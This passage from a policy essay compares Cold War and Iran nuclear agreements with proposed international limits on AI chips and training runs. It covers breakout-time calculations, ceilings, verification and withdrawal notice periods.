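Senator Henry Jackson objected to the higher Soviet total. Officials told Congress that American warheads, bombers and technology made up for the difference, according to a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson replied. He apparently meant that the United States could lose its technical lead while the unequal numbers remained. His amendment to the resolution approving the agreement asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration accepted the amendment, and the Pentagon continued to pursue technological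 superiority.

President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, according to the American record in the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*. In a speech published by the Ford Library, Ford argued that these ceilings were well below the forces each country would otherwise have built.

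The effect of even equal ceilings depended on what they counted. Firmage and Henry, in a law review article, point out that the total excluded British and French forces and American weapons in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. The agreement also left the number of warheads largely unrestricted, since 1,320 missiles could carry 13,200 warheads at ten per missile.

An equal ceiling was possible partly because the two arsenals were already similar in size. In 1979, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States 2,283. A ceiling of 2,400 would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 100 and the United States none. Chip stocks differ by seven to one, so an equal cap would be far harder to agree on.

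The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept equal totals and added limits on the warheads each type of missile could carry. The Senate never approved it. Both countries said they would observe it anyway, but the United States abandoned that commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

### Why the Iran deal needed three limits

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers set limits meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could get that material in two to three months.

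Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share, and a weapon typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. The Iran nuclear deal set 15-year limits of 3.67% on enrichment and 300 kilograms on Iran's stock of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. It also set a ten-year limit of 5,060 on the number of centrifuges enriching uranium, out of about 19,000 that Iran had installed.

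The breakout formula resembles the one for a training run:

**breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (centrifuges × work each centrifuge does per year)**

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units from natural uranium, 52 from uranium at 3.67%, and 10 from uranium at 20%. The table shows what would happen if the deal lacked one of its limits. It assumes a bomb needs 25 kilograms of 90% uranium and each centrifuge does 0.9 units a year.

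| Limits in force | What Iran could use | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 300 kg at 3.67% and 5,060 centrifuges | 10 months |
| No limit on centrifuges | 300 kg at 3.67% and 19,000 centrifuges | 12 weeks |
| No limit on the stock | Over 1,100 kg at 3.67% and 5,060 centrifuges | 15 weeks |
| No limit on enrichment | 300 kg at 20% and 5,060 centrifuges | 3 weeks |

With all three limits in place, the calculated breakout time is close to the official estimate of a year. Removing any one of them cuts it to less than four months.

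Chips are like centrifuges because both determine how fast a country can work, and a permitted model is like partly enriched uranium because it contains work already done. A cap on chips alone would let a country get very close to a dangerous model before breaking the agreement, which is a reason to limit training runs too. But Iran would have needed over 100 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium for a bomb, while a developer needs only one copy of a model to continue training it. Limiting the number of copies would therefore not be an effective substitute for the Iran deal's third limit, on the uranium stockpile.

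The design favored the other powers, because only Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. The limits had worked while both sides observed the deal, but Iran still had the centrifuges and knowledge to exceed them.

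### How far the comparison with chips holds

Limiting warships and missiles saved governments money. The Washington treaty lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" among its aims, and Naval Gazing (2019) credits the Depression with helping the 1930 negotiations succeed. Chips, however, earn money for their owners and do useful work for customers. A stock cap would sacrifice some of that income, more than a run limit would, so governments would have a weaker economic reason to accept it than they had for the naval totals.

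AI technology also changes much faster than warships did. The Washington treaty generally let navies replace a capital ship after 20 years and scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight. If AI training methods improved threefold a year, the computation needed to train a given model would fall about 6,600-fold in eight years. Negotiators would have to revise a run limit far more often than that, and each time the two countries could argue again about which of them it favored.

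The naval negotiators did have to deal with machines that could serve more than one purpose. Merchant ships could be converted into warships, so the negotiators banned fitting them for weapons in peacetime, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Converting a merchant ship takes visible work in a shipyard, but a data center can switch from serving customers to training a model with the same chips. A similar ban would therefore have to restrict the connections between chips or the software they run.

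Iran's centrifuges are a closer match to AI chips, because the same machines can make fuel for power plants or material for bombs. But inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and they have no equally simple test for how much computation was used to train a model. The Iran deal also put one country under close inspection by stronger ones, whereas the United States and China would each have to accept similar inspections from a rival.

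A limit on single training runs resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons but did not limit their number. Both restrict events rather than objects such as ships or missiles, which remain available to count. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about how accurately they could measure an explosion from a distance, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. A training run produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a large nuclear test, which can be detected thousands of kilometers away.

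Governments also had more time to react under the old treaties. Battleships took years to build, and the Washington treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, while SALT I required six months'. In the earlier example, the United States could complete a forbidden run in 21 days using a tenth of its chips, so a notice period would protect China only if the United States honored it.
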